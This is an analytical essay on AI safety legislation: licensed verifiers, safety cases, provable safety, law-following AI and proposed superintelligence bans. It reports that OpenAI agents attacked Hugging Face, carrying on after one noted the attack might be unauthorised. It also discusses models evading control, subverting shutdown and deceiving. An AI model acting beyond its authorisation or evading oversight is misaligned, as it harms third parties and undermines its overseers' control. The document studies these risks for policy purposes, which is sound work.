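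The bill would also limit verifiers' accountability by making them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless someone could prove that their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Few firms would probably take the work without some protection, because a single claim could bankrupt them. The main sanction left is loss of the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models that a verifier approved turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but the sanction only applies if someone discovers the shortfall.

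A regulator could discover more incompetent verifiers without waiting for a disaster. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to check verifiers' findings. She could also give verifiers models with planted flaws and see who finds them, much as researchers did in the blind exercise on hidden objectives. This would expose incompetent verifiers quickly, although a verifier that finds planted flaws might still miss kinds of flaws that nobody has thought to plant.

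Two California bills from 2025 would also rely on outside assessors. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and early versions gave certified developers some protection against lawsuits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. Neither bill specifies a numerical level of acceptable risk, and neither had become law by the end of that year.

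### Who has to prove what

The FRONTIER Act's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't escape it through distillation. Breaking the order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

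The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this could cover a model that poses a material risk today of a disaster years from now, though a court might read "imminent" more narrowly. Either way, the government would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would make it much harder to stop a model, because the Commerce Department would need a court order. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, no other federal agency could suspend a model, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Quartz (2026) reported that the draft is based on a framework Anthropic published in June, which also listed AI-accelerated AI development among the catastrophic risks.

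The draft drew heavy criticism, much of which the newsletter thezvi collected. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the government would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI criticised the lack of licensing for evaluators, who would only have to register. He expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. But he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred parts of it, such as the provisions on auditors' access to information, to the FRONTIER Act.

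Bullock also gives a reason for wanting a narrower emergency power: a president could use a broad one against a company he disliked. Anthropic has grounds for that worry, since CNA reports that the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The company also has a commercial interest in being hard to stop, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

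Both bills require the government to prove that a halt is justified. This works when there is good evidence of danger, but when the evidence is too weak to show either danger or safety, the developer can continue. In the Hugging Face case, even OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until nine days after the break-in began, so the government could not have shown an imminent risk before then.

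Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July. Roman Yampolskiy, who had proposed review boards in 2012, called the Act a "positive step" in Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The Act's most contested feature is that it would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. More than 200 state legislators had already protested against similar wording in a June draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In November Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, Lau and colleagues report, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse when the new Congress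 meets in January 2027 unless the current one passes it first.

Anthropic's text is still an unofficial draft. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that on 20 October the company promised lawmakers more precise wording on which state laws the bill would override. The criticisms of the bill's licensing and emergency provisions concern much more than that wording.

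### Making the developer argue for safety

A law can reverse the burden of proof by requiring a safety case. The developer must then argue that its system is safe enough, and everyone treats the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways already use safety cases in this way. Buhl and colleagues sketch what one might look like for a frontier model available to anyone with a free account:

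1. The developer makes a claim and states its scope. In the sketch, the claim is that the model's yearly chance of killing 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million. It holds only for the described model, safeguards and kind of access. It also allows for about a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, after which the developer needs a new case.
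2. An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones. The sketch argues that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because it lacks every ability on a list of dangerous ones.
3. Evidence supports each smaller claim. It includes test results, reports by outside attackers, and the opinions of experts on which abilities belong on the list.
4. A reviewer, preferably an independent one, looks for gaps. The company's board or a regulator then decides whether the model may go ahead.

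The steps let a reviewer question assumptions that a list of completed tests would hide, such as that the list of abilities is complete and that the testers tried hard enough. She can also see that no evidence in step 2 or 3 establishes the figure in step 1. Tests and expert opinions may show that a disaster is unlikely, but nobody can calculate from them that its probability is below one in ten million.

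Buhl and colleagues see advantages in both fixed rules and safety cases. Rules are cheaper to follow, easier for the public to examine, and applied more consistently. Safety cases do better when experts don't know which precautions work, when rules are slow to change, and when companies know far more than the regulator. Buhl and colleagues think the first and last of these conditions are likely for frontier AI, and that the few companies involved can afford to make safety cases. The comparison is convincing, because a legislature that wrote detailed technical rules now would probably choose some bad ones and then be stuck with them.

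Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe in them. Critics say the cases create false confidence because good ones are very hard to write and bad ones are hard to spot. A reviewer who depends on the developer for information may approve a weak case in good faith. A legislature must therefore choose between two versions of the rule. It can forbid release unless the risk really is low, which would be enough to keep people safe if followed, but no developer can be sure of obeying it. Or it can forbid release unless a reviewer is convinced that the risk is low, which developers can obey, but which keeps people safe only if the reviewer is right.

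In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case written that early would cover training and testing as well as release, but it is harder to make because there is no model to test yet. The developer can instead argue that it will contain whatever emerges, for instance through isolated environments, constant monitoring and planned stops for testing.

Such a case might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to write down its assumptions that the agents worked separately and that many of them had no internet access, and explain how it would know if either assumption failed. Both had failed weeks before the break-in. If the case had lapsed as soon as staff noticed a failure, OpenAI would have had to stop and make a new case. The staff who noticed would have needed to know what the case assumed, which takes organising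 in a large company.

### Would an honest standard amount to a pause?

If developers must make a convincing safety case and none can, the rule bars them from proceeding. Defenders of safety cases can reasonably say that this is the purpose of the rule. The rule's effect would depend on what kind of argument developers must make for a given model.

If a model lacks a dangerous ability, its developer can argue that it cannot cause the harm. METR made this kind of judgement when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Such arguments are imperfect, but a strict reviewer might accept some of them, and work on less capable models could continue.

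The safety case for GPT-6 Astra needs a different argument for cyberattacks because OpenAI has established that the model can carry them out. The case must rest on safeguards, such as refusals, monitors and limits on who can use the full version. Attackers can test these safeguards, so a reviewer has evidence to assess. She would probably find it hard to approve the case if the limit on risk were one in ten million per year, and much easier if it were one in 100.

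If a system could defeat its safeguards, its developer would have to argue that it won't try. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of such systems". An honest reviewer would have to reject every such argument until researchers find a method, so the standard would amount to a pause for the most capable systems. To prevent loss of control, the standard would have to cover training and internal use as well as release. Otherwise, companies could keep building these systems and using them internally.

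Unlike a ban, such a pause is one that any company could end by producing a sound argument, so all of them would have a strong commercial reason to pay for alignment research. They would have an equally strong reason to persuade the reviewer to accept a weaker argument. With several developers and reviewers, the first approval would probably come from those who most underestimated the risk, even if everyone was honest.

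A regulator could avoid the pause by accepting the strongest safety case that current methods allow. Developers could comply and useful work would continue, but the standard would be much the same as reasonable care in SB 1047, because it would measure each company's precautions against what the others can do.

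## Could the law require proof of safety, or an AI that obeys the law?

A safety case has to convince a reviewer, and reviewers make mistakes. A law could go further and require a mathematical proof that a system will not cause a given harm. Or it could require AI systems to obey the law themselves, as people must. Unlike disclosure duties, which apply to the developer's conduct, both rules concern how the system behaves.

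### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that the most dangerous systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Their guarantee has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is.
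- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The strongest version relies on formal verification, which uses logic to show that a program meets a specification for every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone tries.

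Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because engineers make bridges safe by estimating the loads and adding a safety margin.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) describe a possible legal requirement under which every powerful AI program would carry a proof that it meets society's safety standards. The law would oblige hardware providers to make sure their machines run only programs with such a proof. They compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the standard automatically. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making AGI illegal unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds.

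Proofs would make a regulator's job much easier, because checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker that is only about 300 lines long. A regulator with such a checker wouldn't have to trust the developer, or even the AI that wrote the proof, but would still have to judge whether the world model and the specification are right.

### A tank that must not overflow

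Suppose a tank overflows at 100 cm. Once a minute, a controller reads the water level and opens or closes the inlet valve. The world model makes four assumptions:

- The level starts below 96 cm.
- It rises by at most 2 cm a minute while the valve is open, and not at all while it is closed.
- The sensor is never wrong by more than 1 cm.
- The valve closes within a minute of the order.

The specification is that the level always stays below 100 cm. To meet it, the controller closes the valve whenever the reading is 95 cm or more.

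If a reading is below 95 cm, the true level is below 96 cm, so it will be below 98 cm at the next reading. If that reading is 95 cm or more, the controller signals the valve to close. The level can rise by at most another 2 cm before the valve shuts, so it stays below 100 cm. The valve then stays shut until a reading falls below 95 cm, when the true level is again below 96 cm, so the tank never overflows.

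The proof covers every pattern of inflow that the assumptions allow, including patterns no tester would think of. A neural network could decide when to fill the tank, as long as the controller can always overrule it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already prove similar results for robots and drones.

But the proof doesn't cover a jammed valve or rain coming through the roof. It also doesn't show that the specification is sensible. A controller that never opened the valve would meet the specification, even if a hospital depended on the water. This is another case of misspecification, and the verifier wouldn't detect it.

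Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proven result holds for n steps with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

The controller takes 525,600 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the proof guarantees only a 59% chance of a year without an overflow. If ε is one in a billion, it guarantees 99.95%. Engineers have to test real valves and sensors to find out which value of ε applies, so they still need evidence even with a proof.

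### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that verifying advanced AI is mathematically impossible. They usually cite Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A non-trivial property is one that some programs have and others lack, such as never producing a harmful output.

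Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with a thought experiment in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Suppose a verifier could always judge correctly whether a program is safe. A programmer could then write a program that runs this verifier on its own code, does something harmful if the answer is "safe", and behaves safely if the answer is "harmful". The verifier would be wrong in both cases, so no such verifier can exist.

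Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but developers can still build a particular program they can prove safe, as the tank controller shows. Melo and colleagues draw the same distinction and recommend building AI out of components that developers have already proved safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that nobody can verify the alignment of an AGI, which goes too far if it means that no AGI could ever come with a proof.

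A law could require developers to prove that their systems are safe and ban any system without a proof, so it wouldn't need a procedure that works for all programs either. This would also forbid some safe programs, because nobody would be able to prove that they are safe.

Real computers are finite, so in principle a verifier could check every input to a neural network of fixed size. In practice there are too many inputs to check. A prompt of 40 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^320 possible values, or about 2 × 10^96, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Some methods are more efficient than trying every input, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that the general problem is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward networks. No known method therefore solves every case efficiently, though some networks and some properties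 may be easy to verify.

AI agents are even harder to prove safe because they run a model repeatedly in a loop. A proof about one reply doesn't cover a long chain of actions, and the chain might never end. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps.

Melo and colleagues also describe a way to avoid analysing the network. A separate program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system then provably never releases an output that the judge would reject. They consider writing the judge the main difficulty in practice.

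### Harm is harder to define than a water level

Among other applications, Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that checks DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them, to verify that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. The world model would have to connect molecular structures to disease. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that this would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has trillions of more complicated cells.

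A chatbot might be even harder to model, because whether its advice causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A capable system could also exploit any measurable proxy for harm, as the CoastRunners program exploited its game's scoring.

One of their replies is that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what people will do, because it can allow for a range of behaviour, just as the tank's model allows for any inflow up to 2 cm a minute. This works when the range is narrow. But if the model allows for anything a reader might do, it will include readers who use ordinary chemistry lessons to hurt someone. The proof would then fail for most useful chatbots.

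Another reply is that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires an accurate understanding of the world, and that if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model must be too. However, the AI's understanding may be inside a network that nobody can read. The AI also needs only one plan that works, whereas a proof has to cover everything the AI might do.

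Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. A regulator can then dispute an assumption about, for example, how fast a tank fills or how a virus spreads.

One of the paper's co-authors later answered critics in an online post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, and wanted the proposal's defenders to say so directly if it really amounts to not building such systems. The proposal does currently amount to not building the most capable general-purpose systems.

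### What developers can prove today

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems with safety proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. They propose letting a neural network learn a task, then translating what it learned into ordinary code.

In his talk, Tegmark gives a small example in which he and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method and wrote it as a Python program, and they used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly. The experiment shows that the approach can work, but programmers already knew how to write an addition program. Nobody knows how to write ordinary code that does everything a frontier model does.

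Most existing proofs concern software and hardware with precise specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro's main example is seL4, a core for operating systems that took experts "gargantuan effort" to verify. NASA engineers used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They checked the logic of the design, but didn't prove that the rover would land safely. Software with a correct proof can still fail if the hardware doesn't behave as assumed, and Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into some verified systems this way.

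AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023, so verifying software should take less expert labour. But this progress doesn't mean that anyone can state what should be proved about a general-purpose model. No known proof covers a frontier model's effects on the outside world.

A law could start with narrower requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips with a remote off switch, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These would be useful, but proving that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list of dangerous ones doesn't show that the list is complete.

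Hatfield-Dodds objects that verified tools couldn't compete with generally capable AI. This matters less if everyone obeys the rule, because no company would lose business to a less careful rival. But society would still miss out on whatever benefits the unverified systems could have provided.

A law that required proof for all frontier models would therefore fail the test of permitting useful development, since none of today's models could qualify and developers could comply only by not building them. Nobody can yet say the law would be sufficient either, because nobody has written an adequate specification of catastrophic harm. Its greatest strength is that compliance can be checked. It should also hold up fairly well over time, because it doesn't depend on a measure such as training compute.

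Some people would accept the loss of useful systems. In the discussion of *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, an online essay, one commenter points out that engineers can verify neural networks that steer aircraft on a runway, but that streets are too complicated to model in the same way. The commenter says that a law requiring the same verification for cars would work, although it would make self-driving illegal until researchers made a breakthrough.

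### An AI that follows the law

Legislatures and courts have spent centuries describing harmful behaviour, so a statute could use existing law to specify how an AI must behave. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed this for AI agents in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), they want advanced agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people the agents work for.

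The proposal for AI that obeys the law is modeled on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An accountant whose employer tells her to falsify the books has her own duty to refuse. Without this duty, employers could profit from crimes their staff committed for them. AI agents currently have no legal duties, so a capable one may be more likely than an employee to commit a crime when told to.

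Customers have not, on their own, insisted on safe agents. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) finds that this hasn't happened.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to apply human law to AI. Developers could design AI systems to behave as if the law applied to these systems, or legislatures could change the law so that it does. California's and New York's frontier AI laws already mention conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, but they place duties on the developer and don't require the model to refuse such conduct.

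*A Case for AI Safety via Law* argues more broadly that effective legal systems are the best way to address AI safety, whatever the design of the AI. Laws are written for people to read, they reflect values that a society has agreed on, and legislatures can update them. According to the paper, this approach should work even for superintelligence.

### Harm that is legal

Legislators wrote most laws for humans and didn't forbid things that no human could do. One person may legally write to a voter, buy shares or start a company. An AI that did these things millions of times at once, through owners who followed its advice, might gain enormous influence without breaking any law. It could then legally campaign to change laws that restricted it.

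A legislature could close these gaps as it found them, for instance by limiting how much property AI agents may control, but a very capable system would probably find new ones faster than legislators could close them. Kolt and colleagues accept that following the law is not a complete solution and call it a "lower bound" that other safety measures should supplement.

An agent also has to know which law applies. Suppose a user in one country asks an agent on a server in another to publish an accusation against someone in a third. Publishing it may be legal in one of these countries and a crime in another. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the answer could depend on where the server, the developer, the user or the people affected are located. If the agent may choose among these countries' laws, it can choose the weakest. If it has to obey all of them, a repressive government could restrict what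 the agent does for people elsewhere.

Much of criminal law depends on what the accused intended. A false statement is usually fraud only if the speaker meant to deceive, and it's unclear what would count as intent in a neural network. Kolt and colleagues warn that such concepts may not suit AI systems. A legislature could replace them with something more measurable, such as whether the system's calculations predicted that a buyer would be misled. An inspector would then need a reliable way to read those predictions.

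Other laws require judgment, for example about whether someone took reasonable care. A lawyer can estimate how a court would rule, and a capable AI could do the same. Kolt and colleagues mention probabilistic specifications as an option. A developer might make an agent refuse any action with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being illegal. An agent that took a billion actions a day could still break the law an average of up to 100,000 times daily. A much stricter limit might stop it from doing ordinary business, because many honest contracts carry more legal doubt than the limit would allow.

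### Making a system obey

Even with a perfect legal code, developers would still have to make AI systems obey it. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* says that how to instil laws in AI is "mostly left as an exercise for the reader". Commenters objected that this is the hard part. One argued that the proposal depends on some other solution to alignment, and another that an AI that reliably did what people asked would already be safe enough.

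Knowing the law isn't enough to make an AI obey it. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack noted that the attack might be unauthorised, but the agents carried on. Training against such behaviour might not prevent it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes models that perform competently in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal. Similarly, a model trained to obey the law might have learned only to avoid getting caught.

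Kolt and colleagues don't claim to have solved this. Their argument for using law is mainly about who should decide how AI behaves. Companies now write the principles for their own models, often with little public input. In a democracy, elected legislatures make the law in public and courts settle disputes about it. The law is also far more detailed than any company's list of principles, and developers could adapt for AI the methods judges have developed for applying it to new situations. These are good reasons to prefer law as a target, at least in countries where it is made democratically.

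Even if researchers solved alignment, a duty to follow the law would add protection, because a law-following system would refuse to help a user who intended a crime. Developers can already train models to refuse many illegal requests, though this training is not fully reliable.

A statute could forbid developers to release any agent that breaks the law. This is an outcome standard, so today it fails the followability test for the same reason as a rule against causing a catastrophe. It also fails the checkability test, since inspectors can find violations but can't rule them out. A less strict statute could require developers to train agents to obey the law and test whether they do. Developers could follow that, and inspectors could check the records, but the agents might still commit crimes. Both versions fail the sufficiency test, because an agent could cause a catastrophe without breaking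 any law. They do better on the remaining tests, because most useful work is legal and an agent that follows current law would also follow new laws as legislatures passed them.

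## Would a ban on superintelligence be enough, and can it be written?

If no developer can show that the most capable systems are safe, a standard that truly required safety would stop companies from building them. A ban does this openly, and its supporters consider it the only sufficient rule available today. They argue that a superintelligence, being far more capable than people, could get around any control they put on it, so its safety would depend on its goals. Since nobody can yet reliably set or test those goals, a law that lets developers build such a system, whatever its conditions, relies on a method that doesn't exist.

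The premise about control is a prediction about systems nobody has built, but it is reasonable to plan for. The argument also covers only one kind of harm. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop a weaker model from helping someone start an epidemic, or hundreds of weaker agents from joining an attack. And developers would have to stop before their systems become superintelligent, a point nobody can locate, so a ban is sufficient only if the law sets the limit early enough.

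*Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia entry, traces the idea to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that self-improving AI could quickly outgrow human oversight. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has gone further and drafted a treaty.

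Some AI company employees agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, both the House and Senate versions went to committee.

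The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), a one-page summary from 3 September, covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that developers could easily modify to reach that level. The bill text of 23 September is narrower. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system must exceed human performance in most domains or tasks.

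Both versions have a second category for systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity or, in the bill, its destruction. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also from 3 September, included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands".

The earlier definition is close to what others call AGI. According to BillTrack50's summary, a 2025 Senate bill on defence planning defines AGI as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's statement sets a much higher bar, describing superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A model could therefore count as superintelligence under the sponsors' summary but fall far short of the statement's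 definition.

### Is GPT-6 Astra a superintelligence?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, so it is a convenient model to test the definitions on. Neither definition specifies which people to compare a model with. Imagine that testers compare some model with humans in 20 fields and get these invented results:

| Compared with | Fields where the model matches or exceeds | Fields where it exceeds | Summary of 3 September | Bill text of 23 September |
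|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 18 | 17 | Covered | Covered |
| A typical professional in the field | 12 | 9 | Probably covered | Not covered |
| The best expert in the field | 3 | 2 | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The same model is legal or illegal depending on a choice the definition leaves open. The list of fields matters just as much, because testers who count ten branches of mathematics as ten fields will get a different answer from testers who count mathematics once and add nursing, teaching and negotiation.

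Astra probably falls under the summary's definition, because it would only have to match people across a broad range of tasks, and general-purpose models already write, program, answer questions and operate computers. Under the bill text, a court could decide either way. Astra finds software flaws that skilled people have missed for years, but that is only one field. OpenAI could test it in many others and still not know whether it was breaking the law, because there is no official list of fields.

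Nothing that OpenAI has published shows that Astra could disempower humanity. But a model's failure on a test can't prove that it lacks an ability, and in this case nobody could safely run the full test. A company will therefore struggle to prove that its model is far from having this ability, and may find out too late if the model does have it. Sanders and Casar would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That should work for a system that merely outperforms people in most fields, but a system able to disempower humanity might be able to prevent its own destruction.

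The penalties don't solve this problem either. According to The Standard, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so an engineer who honestly believed her model was below the line might escape punishment. This is fair, but it also means she gets no warning from the ban.

Another clause in the bill deals with this more directly. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the capacity to give "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The last targets AI that builds better versions of itself without human input. Casar singled out such AI on a press call,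 according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

Developers can test for these abilities before a system becomes superintelligent, which is an improvement. Read literally, though, the list is far too broad. Any chatbot can write a false sentence that someone believes, and any capable programming model can edit the software that runs it. Astra would almost certainly be illegal under this clause, along with many older models. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't intend that reading. The department or a court would have to decide how much deception or self-modification is too much.

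### A pause until there are rules

The bill's temporary pause is much easier to follow than its permanent ban. The pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act, and the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. The Standard reports that during the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet released.

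OpenAI doesn't publish how much computation it used for Astra, but outsiders estimate that GPT-4 passed 10^25 operations in 2023, so Astra is almost certainly covered. Because Astra was already on sale, it could apparently stay on sale unless the permanent ban or the precursor clause applied. But if OpenAI discovered a dangerous flaw in Astra, the rule against modification would prevent it from retraining the model to remove the flaw. OpenAI could probably still improve separate monitors or withdraw the model.

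During the pause, a fully compliant industry could still use better methods to train models just below the threshold, give existing models more computation at run time, and connect many of them into teams. Whether this was dangerous would depend on how long the pause lasted and how quickly the department lowered the threshold.

The pause would end once the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to Stan. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. None of the accounts of the bill mentions a requirement to show that the rules are adequate before the pause ends.

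So the bill leaves the main question to the new department, which would have to decide what a safe system is, which tests count and how much risk to accept. A department with scientific advisers and some time would probably make better rules than Congress could now, but the question may not have an answer, even for experts. The length of the pause would also depend on the president, who could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and adopting weak rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

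In March 2026, Sanders had proposed a different pause. His bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have stopped the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted legislation "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Companies could still have trained models in their existing data centres. The pause also depended on a later law whose content nobody had settled.

The Future of Life Institute's statement sets a stricter condition for ending its prohibition, which is scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe. A statute would have to turn this into a procedure, for instance by naming a scientific body and setting the majority it needs. The body could still be wrong, but it would at least have to judge whether superintelligence would be safe.

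### Naming the precursors

A lawyer writing on LessWrong opposes defining an AGI ban by its outcome and wants the law to take effect at an earlier stage. There are precedents. European data protection law allows fines for inadequate security even if no one has broken in, and American export law forbids supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. Nuclear agreements set limits such as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missile controls apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

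For AI, the lawyer suggests looking at whether a system can copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically, but offers these only as illustrations. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wrote the *UK ASI Draft Bill* with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. It would likewise prohibit superintelligence while monitoring and restricting its precursors. According to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law.

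A precursor is useful only if inspectors can measure it before the danger arrives and the danger cannot arise without it. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet both conditions, because nobody can build a fission bomb without one of them or a similar material. No one has found an equivalent for superintelligence. Self-copying fails the second condition, because a model could be very dangerous without copying itself, for example if people willingly ran as many copies as it needed.

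A precise list of features can also fail to track the danger a rule is meant to reduce. In 1994 the United States banned semi-automatic "assault weapons" that it identified partly by features such as folding stocks and bayonet mounts. The definition was clear enough to follow, but it had little to do with how deadly a gun was. Manufacturers removed the features and sold otherwise similar rifles, and hunting rifles with more powerful ammunition stayed legal.

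A law could instead define what is permitted. One commenter on the essay proposed banning every AI system except those verifiably incapable of being AGI. Another objected that a similar rule for nuclear weapons would ban a glass of tap water. A third pointed out that there are easy ways to exclude harmless things. For example, there were no nuclear weapons in 1925, so nothing built to a 1925 design is a nuclear weapon.

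The same reasoning works fairly well for AI. Models that people have used widely for several years without a catastrophe are unlikely to cause one by themselves, so a law could permit those models and anything clearly weaker. Some supporters of the campaign group PauseAI want a halt at roughly the current level of ability for similar reasons. This approach leaves a safety margin, but the law would need a way to judge whether a new model is weaker than a permitted one, and a small model with a better training method might not be weaker.

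### Can courts handle a vague ban?

TsviBT doubts that the lack of an exact definition is fatal. Murder depends on what the killer intended and believed, which nobody can observe directly, and courts decide such cases anyway. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* offers three candidate rules:

1. Nobody may write an AGI.
2. Nobody may pay someone for a job whose description explicitly mentions making AGIs.
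3. Nobody may conspire to write an AGI.

A statute would replace the word AGI with something like "computer programs that learn, perform tasks, or answer questions in full generality". TsviBT, who claims to know "roughly nothing about policy", notes that this definition has to be broad enough to cover a general-purpose AI scientist, but that a company could claim its system only thinks and never acts. TsviBT also wonders whether a law could ban "unbounded algorithmic search", but doesn't define the term.

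To follow the first rule, a programmer has to know what her program will be able to do, which is a problem with any ban on an outcome. A company could comply with the second just by rewriting its job advertisements. The third is more useful. Several companies openly say that they aim to build AGI or superintelligence, and Meta has named a laboratory after superintelligence. A court wouldn't need an exact definition of either term to find that these companies intended to build what they announced.

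However, a rule about intentions stops only those who intend the result. A company could set out to make a better programming assistant, improve it every few months, and eventually build AGI without planning to. Even with full compliance, the third rule would end only deliberate attempts to build AGI.

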